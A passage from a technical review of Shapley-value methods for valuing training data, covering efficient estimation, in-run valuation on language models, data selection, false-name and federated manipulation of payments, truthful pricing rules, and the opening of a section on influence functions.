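A weather centre can estimate the value of a reading with a model it already has. Training data is harder to value because the exact Shapley formula needs a separately trained model for each of the $2^n$ groups that $n$ contributors can form, which is more than a billion models for 30 contributors. Researchers have reduced the computation by testing fewer groups, by using a simpler model and, since 2024, by calculating the data's value at each step of a single training run.

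### Sampling orders instead of testing every group

Ghorbani and Zou named this use of the Shapley value Data Shapley in 2019. They estimated it by truncated Monte Carlo sampling, which Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, summarise. The procedure is:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, measuring each model's accuracy on a validation set (data kept out of training).
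3. Credit each example with the change in accuracy when it joined.
4. Stop once new examples barely change the accuracy, and give the rest of the order zero.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each example's credits.

Jia and Pei (2026) give a small example with three data providers in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*. When the data is added in the order 1, 2, 3, the model's score rises from 0 to 2, then to 5, then to 9, so the providers are credited with 2, 3 and 4. In the order 2, 3, 1, the score rises from 0 to 1, then to 6, then to 9, so provider 2 is credited with 1, provider 3 with 5 and provider 1 with 3. The averages for providers 1, 2 and 3 are 2.5, 2 and 4.5. The averages add up to the full score of 9 however many orders are used, but the split between providers is only an estimate, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

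A single order of 1,000 examples can still require training 1,000 models. If accuracy levels off after 200 examples, truncation avoids training the other 800 models, but the remaining examples all get zero credit for that order, even if they would have slightly raised or lowered accuracy.

Valuing whole datasets instead of single examples makes $n$ much smaller. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does this for language models. It uses 64 random orders of the datasets, trains a small model in place of the real one, and stores each result so that it never trains on the same group twice. Twenty datasets form over a million groups, but 64 orders require training on at most 1,129 of them. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also values whole datasets, in this case collections of preferences used to adjust a model's behaviour.

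A company that pays contributors for each prediction needs new values for every test case. Sun and colleagues train a second network to output these values. They still have to train many models on subsets of the data to teach this network, but only once. To save more time, they stop training those models early and treat each group of distant examples as a single player. With 100 examples in ten equal groups, valuing one example involves the ten members of its own group and the nine other groups, which makes 19 players instead of 100. They tested the method on image classifiers.

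### A simpler model, and different weights

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by copying the labels of the most similar training examples, so it needs no training. In 2019, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues found an exact formula for Shapley values in this kind of model. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes the approach as practical and widely adopted.

The formula is simplest when the classifier copies only the single nearest example. Number the $n$ training examples by their distance from a validation case, with 1 the nearest. Let $r_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right label for that case and 0 if it doesn't. Then, working inwards from the farthest example,

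$$\phi_n=\frac{r_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{r_i-r_{i+1}}{i}.$$

Examples $i$ and $i+1$ can contribute different amounts only when no closer example is present to override them both, which has probability $1/i$. Suppose three examples, from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The total is 1 because the full set classifies the case correctly. The middle example has a negative value because, in one of the six possible orders, it is added just after the farthest example and changes a right answer to a wrong one.

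The only substantial computation is sorting the examples by distance. However, the resulting values apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and an example that helps that classifier may do little for a neural network trained on the same data.

Other researchers kept the original model and changed the weights on groups of different sizes. The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight. With 1,000 examples, about half the weight therefore falls on groups of more than 500, where random variation between training runs easily hides the effect of one more example. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley can put more weight on small groups, where each example has a larger effect. Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf gives every group equal weight. Nearly all groups that can be drawn from 1,000 examples have between 450 and 550 members, so groups near half the full size largely determine the result.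 *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) says that Data Banzhaf produces more stable values when training involves randomness. Neither variant guarantees that the values add up to the total, and both still require retraining the model many times.

### Crediting each step of one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, needs only the training run that produces the model. A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates each example's gradient, which describes how the error on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. The program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. If it used only a subset $S$ of the batch, the parameters would go from $w_t$ to

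$$w_{t+1}(S)=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_z,$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of example $z$ and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. The quality of $S$ is the amount by which this step would reduce the loss, a measure of error, on a validation example. Because the step is small, the slope of the loss gives a good approximation:

$$v_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z .$$

Here $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation example. Under this approximation, a training example adds the same amount to every group, so the program doesn't need to average over orders. The example's Shapley value for the step is $\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z$, which is positive if learning from it also reduces the validation loss. Additivity then lets the program sum an example's values over all steps and all validation examples. The values of all the examples add up to approximately the reduction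 in validation loss over the whole run.

This first-order version ignores interactions within a batch. A second-order version includes the curvature of the loss, in a matrix $H_t$, and gives each example

$$\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{T}H_t\sum_{j\in\text{batch}}g_j .$$

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $w=0$, and the validation loss is $(w-1)^2/2$. Two identical examples each have a gradient of −1, and the step size is 0.1. The first-order value of each example is 0.1. With the curvature term, it is 0.1 − 0.005 × 2 = 0.09. The two values sum to 0.18, exactly the reduction in loss when $w$ moves from 0 to 0.2. Either example would have a value of 0.095 if it were alone in the batch, so the presence of the other lowers its value by 0.005.

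Calculating the dot products looks expensive, because a normal training program adds up the gradients of a batch without ever forming them separately. Forming them one by one would make training slower by at least the number of examples in the batch. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call the ghost dot-product. Consider a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. For one example, the gradient of each weight is the product of an input, from a list $a$, and an error signal, from a list $\delta$. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

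$$\sum_{j,k}(a_j\delta_k)(a'_j\delta'_k)=(a\cdot a')(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the right-hand side needs only two dot products, each between lists of 1,000 numbers. Ordinary training already calculates these lists. If the program adds the validation example to the batch, it can obtain every dot product in the same backward pass, the stage of training that calculates derivatives.

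Wang and colleagues timed the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The first-order version took almost the same time as ordinary training. The second-order version took about twice as long because it needs another backward pass. Both were over 30 times faster than computing each gradient directly. The slope formula was fairly accurate. In the published version, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), its results had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the actual one-step changes in loss.

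### Which text earned credit

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a version of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, without copyrighted material. In one experiment they valued a random subset of about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Although the Pile's creators had already filtered the collection, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss.

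This is good evidence that the values contain useful information, because it comes from retraining. But the saving only applies to later runs, since getting the values requires a full run first. A negative value also doesn't prove that a text is bad. Many of the removed texts were noisy, but some may have just been unlike the validation data.

For a validation text about mathematics, scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the Pile would suggest. General web pages contributed positively in the first few training steps, then negatively, and finally almost nothing. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, after which specialised text becomes more useful.

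They also measured whether a text gets credit for output that doesn't copy it. They took a Wikipedia article about a musician and had another AI model write a story on a similar topic. Over several such trials, the original text ranked on average about 142nd among some 320,000 training texts by second-order value, and about 20,900th by shared words alone. The researchers conclude that authors deserve some royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking shows that the method can detect related content, but it doesn't establish how much anyone should be paid, because a text can rank 142nd and still account for a tiny share of the result.

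### What the in-run value measures

Ghorbani and Zou's version of Data Shapley averages an example's effect over models trained on many subsets of the data. The in-run value applies to one model, with its particular starting parameters and order of batches, so it suits someone who wants to understand or pay for the model in use.

But the calculation doesn't measure what would happen if an example were missing from the whole run, because every step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced. Removing the example would change the parameters at the first step that used it, and so change the starting point of every later step. Someone who wants to know the effect of deleting data still has to retrain.

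Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate some of what this leaves out. They calculate the effect of removing one example from one training step and carry the difference forward to the final model, which gives a leave-one-out value for that particular run. They applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile. Examples had a large effect very briefly at the start, much less for a long time after that, and more again towards the end. Two people who supplied identical text could therefore earn different amounts because of where a random shuffle put it. The pattern is still useful for choosing data, because selecting good batches only in the early and late periods, less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as selecting them throughout.

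In-Run Data Shapley also requires a validation set before training begins, because it calculates values as the model learns. A developer who discovers a new kind of harmful behaviour after release can therefore only approximate the values for it, using intermediate versions of the model saved during training.

The values also depend on the training algorithm. The formulas above assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers mostly use Adam, which scales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients. Wang and colleagues used the SGD formula as a substitute for an Adam one. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam and compares both versions with the measured effect of single Adam steps. Within one run, the correlation with the measured effect was above 0.99 for the Adam version and 0.84 for the SGD version.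 With the Adam version, GPT-2 small trained at about 95% of normal speed.

The values from a run trained with SGD and a separate run trained with Adam had a correlation of only about 0.11. For estimates from retraining, the correlation was even lower, at about 0.06. Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise, since two runs with the same algorithm wouldn't agree perfectly either. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to price data before knowing how a buyer will train on it.

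Ding and colleagues also removed low-valued examples from a set of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a small language model with Adam. Accuracy was 88.8% after they removed the lowest-valued 10% and 87.0% after they removed a random 10%. When they removed 20%, the advantage over random removal was 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 validation examples, which is too small to be much evidence of a benefit.

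### The largest models so far

The largest model in this line of work for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, is Pythia-410M, which Wang and colleagues added in the 2025 version of their paper. The largest for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a narrower task, is Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* to value examples for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing repeated fine-tuning with a faster approximation. They knew of no larger model in work on efficient Data Shapley.

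Both models are small by 2026 standards. The first-order in-run formula could also be used on a much larger model, since it adds only a small fraction to the computation of ordinary training. The calculation has to happen inside the training program, so a company training such a model has the access it needs, but an outsider does not. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey from October 2026, also covers substitutes that need no training, including one that prompts a language model to estimate an example's value. These are easier to scale up, but such an estimate has none of the guarantees that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing money.

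### How far the values move

A contributor's value can change even if their data stays the same. Shen and colleagues added random noise to the features of validation examples and recalculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values. On an artificial dataset and six real ones, including credit-card records and newsgroup posts, the training examples' values moved towards zero and fewer were positive.

The noise changes which training examples are closest to each validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions then tend to cancel out, which narrows the range of values. Away from the boundary, the main effect is that fewer training examples have a positive total. Someone could add such noise to protect the privacy of the people in the validation set, but a buyer who pays a fixed rate per unit of value could also add it to reduce the bill. Shen and colleagues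 propose rescaling the noisy values to restore their original spread and the original fraction of positive ones. Their correction works well in tests, but finding the original spread and fraction requires the clean validation set, and anyone who has that set could use it to calculate the values directly.

Jia and Pei study how a provider's Shapley value varies when its data changes. Privacy rules might allow a hospital with a million records to share only 500 randomly chosen ones at a time, and each batch would give it a different Shapley value. In their example with three providers, a second random draw of data reduced provider 3's estimate from 4.5 to 2.5 and raised provider 2's from 2 to 3.5. Some of the change comes from using only two orders of adding providers per draw. Jia and Pei recommend estimating the variance as well as the average, so that buyers can tell a consistently useful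 provider from a lucky one. Averaging over $m$ independent draws divides the variance by $m$, so four draws halve the standard deviation of a provider's payment. They also reuse records from earlier draws to make fewer requests to each provider, and they tested their methods with up to 1,000 providers.

With many contributors, the values start to follow a simple pattern. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* keeps one dataset fixed while the number of contributors, $I$, grows. Its Shapley value approaches

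$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\Big(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac{1}{I-1}\Big),$$

where $n_i$ is the size of the dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how far the dataset differs from the others in a direction that improves the model. The series arises because a dataset that joins $k$ others makes up about $n_i/(k\bar n)$ of the combined data, and the Shapley value averages over all values of $k$.

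Under the same approximation, a dataset that joins last adds about $(n_i/\bar n)\,c_i/(I-1)$. Its Shapley value is roughly five times that amount with 100 contributors and seven and a half times with 1,000. A payer who used Shapley values to price one more similar dataset would therefore pay far too much.

These figures may be inaccurate. The approximation error shrinks only slightly faster than the value itself, so it could be large with 100 contributors. The analysis also assumes that performance depends on the mix of data, not the amount, whereas real models usually improve with more data of the same kind.

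*The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* makes the broader criticism that the results depend on many decisions by the person doing the valuation, often about matters outside the machine-learning task. The properties that justify the Shapley value apply only once those decisions have been made, and they don't determine which validation set or training algorithm to use.

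### Choosing data by its value

The standard test of a valuation method, according to *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential-Decision-Making* (2025), is to rank the examples by value, train a model on the highest-valued ones, and plot its performance against the number of examples. This roughly assumes that high-valued examples make the best training set, which would let a developer select data by keeping the top-ranked candidates. On this test, Data Shapley clearly beat random selection in some studies but did no better in others.

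In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why with an example of three clients who hold training data. The validation set consists of equal parts A, B and C. In one case, each client has data for a different part, so any two clients together get 2/3 of the validation set right. In the other case, clients 1 and 2 both have data for A and B, and client 3 has data for C. Clients 1 and 2 together still get 2/3 right, but clients 1 and 3 get all of it right. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford data from two clients and knows only the clients' Shapley values can't tell whether it matters which two they choose.

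Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any set of Shapley values is consistent with either of two datasets being the better one, so without further assumptions, a rule based only on the values can't guarantee better results than a coin toss. The proof also covers leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf. But this is a worst-case result, and real datasets have structure that can help. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, and the buyer wants exactly as many examples as there are clean ones, then picking the examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal. This may explain why Data Shapley is good at finding mislabelled examples and much less reliable at choosing between good ones.

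Tian and colleagues respond by keeping the values for each validation example separate instead of averaging them. In the second case above, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for part A, 1/2 for part B and 0 for part C, while client 3 has 0, 0 and 1. These values show that clients 1 and 2 overlap. For each validation example, they then add up the selected data's values and apply a function with diminishing returns, such as $1-e^{-x}$. Finally, they sum the results over the validation set. Clients 1 and 2 have totals of 1, 1 and 0, which gives 0.63 + 0.63 + 0 = 1.26. Clients 1 and 3 have totals of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives 0.39 + 0.39 + 0.63 = 1.42, so the method correctly ranks this pair higher.

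The method, called NASH, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that raises this score the most. It needs no extra training, because estimating the average value already involves calculating the separate values. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took under a minute. In the main experiments, on models from simple classifiers to Llama-2-7B, Tian and colleagues found that NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every training set size they tried. NASH also helped when they added wrong labels, where ordinary Data Shapley already does well. Weighting small groups more heavily, as some versions of Beta Shapley do, helped when they wanted only a few examples.

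NASH selects from examples that already have Shapley values, so the developer must have access to all of them before selecting any. A hospital network could use it to choose which of its existing records to use in its next model, but not to decide whether to pay for a new study of patients it has never recorded.

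## Copying or splitting data to collect a larger Shapley payment

The Shapley formula takes the list of contributors as given, but a contributor whose payment depends on the result can change that list by opening a second account. Posing as several contributors to collect more in total is called a false-name split. It increases the contributor's total payment when their data duplicates what others have, or when the others' data is useless without it.

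### Copies under several names

In the example of the two identical test reports, A and B hold the same report, worth 0.368 nats, and earn 0.184 each. Suppose A submits the report again under another name. Whichever of the three copies joins first adds 0.368, and the other two add nothing. Each name comes first in a third of the orders and earns 0.123, so A collects 0.245 and its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The developer still pays for 0.368 nats in total, so A's whole gain comes out of B's payment, and the developer has little reason to investigate.

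With $k$ names, A's share would be $k/(k+1)$. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove more generally that each further copy raises the contributor's total payment or leaves it unchanged, if data adds less to larger groups and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. The first copy brings the largest gain, and the total approaches what the data would be worth alone as more copies are added.

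Copying can raise a contributor's total payment because only the earliest copy in each joining order earns anything, and the earliest of several copies tends to join sooner than a single copy would, when there is more left to add. In an example from Han and colleagues, a contributor adds 3 on average when it joins before two others, 2 when it joins between them and 1 when it joins after both. These positions are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. If it submits its data twice, the earlier copy joins before both others half the time, between them a third of the time and after both a sixth of the time. Its total payment rises to 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 7/3.

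*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) tries to make copying expensive by requiring every seller to also be a buyer. Each participant submits training data along with a task for which it wants a model, and pays according to how much better a model trained on the pooled data performs than one trained on its own data. A participant that submits copied data under an extra name must also submit a task and pay under that name, which offsets what it earns from selling the copy.

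They tested this with two parties and a model that classifies handwritten digits. One party held images of 0 and 8, and the other held images of 2 and 8 and made up to four copies of itself. When the value of a group was just its model's accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with the number of copies. When the value function also counted each participant's own improvement, the copier's combined Shapley value stayed equal to the honest party's.

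The proof behind this market assumes that each party's data adds more when more of the other parties' data is present, whereas the test reports add less. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. The market also excludes outside buyers, like the developer, who want a forecast but have no data to sell.

### Splitting data that others depend on

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which a contributor collects more by splitting its data, without copying any of it. A prediction needs data from both A and B, so the two datasets are worth 1 together and nothing alone. If the contributors join one at a time, whoever joins last gets credit for the whole 1. Each is last in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits its dataset into two parts and submits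 them under different names, and the prediction needs all three pieces. Each name is last in a third of the orders, so A collects 2/3 for the same data.

From this example they derive an impossibility theorem. No payment rule can do both of the following in every case where adding data never makes the prediction worse:

- pay every submitted name exactly its Shapley value, calculated over the submitted names
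- ensure that no contributor can earn more by replacing one name with several.

To prove it, suppose a rule does the first. It must pay A 1/2 when A uses one name. When A uses two names, it must pay 1/3 to each of the three names, so A receives 2/3. A gains by splitting, so the rule fails to do the second. One counterexample is enough because the theorem is about rules that work in every case.

The problem is hard to avoid because a payer who sees only data and account names can't tell whether two accounts belong to one owner or two. If two independent people had supplied the two parts of A's dataset, the right Shapley payment would have been 1/3 each.

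The proportional gain can be larger with more contributors. If all $n$ contributors are necessary, one that splits into $k$ names multiplies its payment by $nk/(n+k-1)$. With ten contributors, splitting in two raises the payment by 82%. A fee for each extra account would limit splitting. In the example with A and B, a second name gains A 1/6 and a third gains another 1/12, so a fee of 0.1 would deter the third name but not the second.

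Splitting does not raise A's total under raw Banzhaf values, which give every group equal weight. With one name, A completes the set in one of the two groups of others (B, but not the empty group), so A gets 1/2. With two names, each completes the set in only one of four groups and gets 1/4, so A's total is still 1/2. With three names, the total falls to 3/8. Han and colleagues show the same pattern for exact copies, where the first copy leaves the total unchanged and further copies lower it.

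However, the split still lowers B's raw Banzhaf value from 1/2 to 1/4. The payments add up to only 3/4, and if the payer scales them up to distribute the full 1, A again receives 2/3. The same thing happens with the test reports. Banzhaf values remove the incentive to split in these examples only if the payer leaves part of the money undistributed.

### Paying for groups of similar submissions

Burnat and Davidson propose valuing submissions in groups instead of treating each name as a separate contributor. The payer looks for evidence that submissions are copies, such as identical files, very similar content or a shared source record, and groups the linked submissions. It then trains models on one representative from each group, calculates a Shapley value for each group, and divides that value among the names in the group. The payer can use Banzhaf or Beta Shapley values instead, and Burnat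 and Davidson call the whole family quotient semivalues.

In Han and colleagues' example, grouping the two copies would bring the total back from 7/3 to 2. Burnat and Davidson prove that a false-name split gains nothing if it leaves the groups, their representatives and the owner's share of each group unchanged.

The condition on the owner's share is a problem for the test reports. A's two copies and B's one are all in the same group, which is worth 0.368. If the payer divides this equally among the names, A gets 2/3 of it again. Grouping stops A from gaining at the expense of people with different data, but the payer still needs a rule for dividing the money among people with the same data.

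Reliable records of who had the data first would help. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, consider a company that packages other people's data and could claim half the data's Shapley value by duplicating it. They value the original data first and pay for a copy only if it adds something. Under this rule, A would gain nothing from a second copy. But if B had independently run the same test a day after A, B would get nothing either, and both would have a reason to falsify the date.

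Burnat and Davidson tested grouping on DataMarket-Gym, a benchmark they built with simulated contributors who try to inflate their payments. In the main experiment, eight contributors each supply 60 examples to train a simple classifier, and one of them cheats. The manipulation gain is the cheater's total payment divided by what they would have earned honestly, so 1 means cheating had no effect. The results are averages over 50 runs.

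| Attack | Shapley value of each name | Raw Banzhaf value of each name | Shapley value of groups of similar examples | Shapley value of groups with known owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean split into three names | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

With grouping, the gain from copying falls from 1.74 to 0.96, so the cheater earns slightly less than an honest contributor would. But grouping doesn't help against a clean split, where the cheater divides the 60 examples among three accounts with no overlap, because there are no copies for the payer to find.

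A looser definition of similarity makes clean splits more profitable. When Burnat and Davidson lowered the similarity threshold to 0.85, where 1 is the closest possible match, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84. The payer was then grouping honest contributors with the cheater, who took a larger share of the group's payment by having more names in it.

The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. For one set of images, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the gain from altered copies. For news articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below worked, but those of 0.95 and above failed to detect the copies and left a gain of 1.78. Burnat and Davidson give a method for estimating a workable range in advance, and the method worked on an image dataset they hadn't used to develop it.

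To stop owners profiting from clean splits, the payer needs evidence about who they are. Burnat and Davidson suggest using identity checks like those at banks, links between accounts, patterns of behaviour and licence records. The last column of the table shows that with perfect knowledge of ownership, the gain from clean splits would be exactly 1.00. Real checks would make mistakes and reduce contributors' privacy.

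These results cover only payments. If the payer trains the final model on everything submitted, the copies can still distort it. The experiments were also small. One run with eight contributors, each supplying 100 news articles, took more than two hours, and grouping saves little computation when most submissions are unique.

### Valuing examples instead of owners

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, found a way to make clean splits unprofitable without knowing who owns which data. In what they call a shell-company attack, a firm divides its data among subsidiaries to raise its total payment. The attack works on average if adding more data of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains, and the gains shrink by less each time. Many learning methods follow this pattern.

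For example, suppose models trained on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 examples score 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15. A and B own two examples each, so each gets 7.5. Then B splits its examples between two companies, one in each. A adds 12 if it joins first, 14 − 8 = 6 if it joins second and 15 − 12 = 3 if it joins last, for an average of 7. B's companies together get the other 8.

Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for every example and pay each owner the sum of its examples' values. Each of the four examples here is worth 3.75, so A and B each get 7.5 however many companies they set up. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies suitable versions of the four Shapley properties and makes a group's value independent of how the other data is grouped.

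Estimating values separately and adding them up for a large group takes a number of model evaluations that grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. One algorithm estimates the sum directly, and the evaluations it needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

The rule protects against regrouping a fixed set of examples, but it counts a copy as a new example. If each test report counts as one example, A still gets 2/3 by submitting its report twice. In the complementary case, A gets 2/3 even without splitting if the payer counts A's dataset as two examples and B's as one.

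Burnat and Davidson point out that the two remedies can be combined. The payer would merge the copies, calculate a Shapley value for each distinct example, and then add up the values by owner. This would address both copying and clean splits, but the payer would still have to decide how to divide the value of an example that several people submitted.

### Cheating while the payer measures

So far the payer has held all the data. In federated learning, contributors keep their data and train a shared model, so the payer can't check what they use. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a contributor can exploit this. After the model is finished, the payer asks the contributors to train again on various subsets of their data to calculate Shapley values. A contributor can behave differently in each of these runs.

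A contributor's total Shapley value is a weighted sum of the scores of all the test models. The weight is positive if the contributor supplies more than its usual share of a subset and negative if it supplies less. Suppose it owns 4 of the 12 blocks of data. A good score for a subset of six blocks raises its payment if three of them are its own and lowers it if only one is. The cheater therefore secretly adds more of its data when its share of the subset is high and corrupts its data when its share is low.

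In experiments with three contributors, the attack raised the cheater's Shapley value by between 106% and 210%, depending on the type of federated learning, and the others lost the same amount. In one setting, the cheater's leave-one-out value rose by a factor of about 530, mainly because the honest value was close to zero. The false values also led to worse choices of data. In the same setting, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate without the attack and 83.5% with it.

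Zheng, Cai and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which calculates each contributor's total only from runs that use all of its data or none of it. Better scores in the runs that include a contributor can then only raise its payment, so contributors who believe that their real, complete data gives the best model do best by submitting it. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in any of the experiments.

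But Truth-Shapley treats each contributor as a single player, which makes a shell-company attack possible. Lee and colleagues' rule avoids that attack by adding up the values of individual examples, but this requires the partial runs that a cheater in federated learning can manipulate. A payer who holds the data can use Lee and colleagues' rule, but one who doesn't is probably better off with Truth-Shapley and identity checks.

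### A fair share and a price

Even if nobody lies about their data or identity, a Shapley value may be a bad price, because a price must also cover the seller's costs, which the buyer usually doesn't know. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market where sellers report their costs and the amount of data bought from each is then chosen to maximize the benefit after costs.

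In one simulation, a buyer wanted to estimate an average and three sellers had relevant data. A seller whose true cost was 5 earned the most by claiming 8 if the market paid Shapley values, and by claiming 9 if it paid leave-one-out values. A seller who claims a higher cost sells less data and so has lower real costs. The market can limit the loss in performance by buying more data from the other sellers. The leave-one-out payment doesn't deduct the cost of those extra purchases.

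Fan and colleagues adapt two payment rules from auction theory under which sellers do best by reporting their true costs. One of them, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, pays a seller the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a test report, which A can produce at a cost of 5 and B at a cost of 8. Shapley values would give A and B 5 each, which doesn't cover B's cost. Under VCG, the developer buys one copy, from A. Without A, it would buy from B and be left with 10 − 8 = 2, so it pays A 10 − 2 = 8.

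A gains nothing by exaggerating its cost, because it receives 8 for any claim below 8 and loses the sale if it claims more. B could win the sale only by claiming less than 5 and would then receive 5 for a report that cost 8 to produce.

The other rule, due to Roger Myerson, pays

$$P=\hat c\,f(\hat c)+\int_{\hat c}^{\infty}f(u)\,du,$$

where $\hat c$ is the cost the seller claims and $f(u)$ is the amount the market would buy if the seller claimed $u$. In the example, $f$ is 1 up to a claim of 8 and 0 above it, so A gets 5 + 3 = 8 again. Fan and colleagues prove that no smaller payment can keep sellers honest and also cover their costs. The two rules give the same payment when the market can freely choose how much to buy from each seller.

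Both rules work only if the market knows what the data is worth to the buyer. Fan and colleagues prove that if buyers can also misstate this value, no rule can at once keep everyone honest, leave nobody worse off for taking part, avoid a deficit and always produce the best trades.

Payment rules that get sellers to report their costs honestly, such as VCG, can also make false names more profitable. Suppose A's and B's datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, and their costs are negligible. VCG pays each of them 1, because the prediction needs both datasets, so the buyer pays 2 for something worth 1. Fan and colleagues have no solution that protects the buyer when datasets complement each other in this way. If A splits its dataset between two names, VCG pays 1 to each name, and A's income doubles.

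## Influence functions on language models and the search for unsafe training data

A developer whose language model gives dangerous advice may want to know which training examples caused this, so as to remove or correct them. The direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and measure what changes, but nobody can retrain a large model once for each of millions of examples. Influence functions instead estimate the result of retraining from derivatives of the finished model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions estimate the effect of each training example on a model in roughly the way FSOI estimates the effect of each observation on a forecast.

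### The formula, and four numbers

Training looks for parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Suppose we give example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}\mathcal L(z_j,\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal L(z_i,\theta).$$

At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and let $H$, the Hessian, be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. As $\epsilon$ rises from zero, the parameters must move to keep the slope at zero, which requires $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+g_i=0$. They therefore move at the rate $-H^{-1}g_i$.

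Now let $f$ be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and let $q$ be its gradient. Removing example $i$ means changing its weight by $-1/N$, so Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the effect as

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1N\,q^{T}H^{-1}g_i .$$

The gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ determines how far they move, and they move further in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. The gradient $q$ converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

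As a simple example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ for every data point in the set 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is $(\theta-x)^2/2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. We want the effect on $\theta$ itself, so $q=1$, and the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

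The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain after the removal. For a mean, the true shift is $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, so the error is negligible with a million examples. The error is larger if we remove a large group. Influence predicts a shift of −1.5 for removing the 10 and +0.25 for removing the 3, or −1.25 together, but removing both shifts the mean from 4 to 1.5, which is twice as far. Filtering experiments often remove a tenth or more of the data, so this error can be large in practice.

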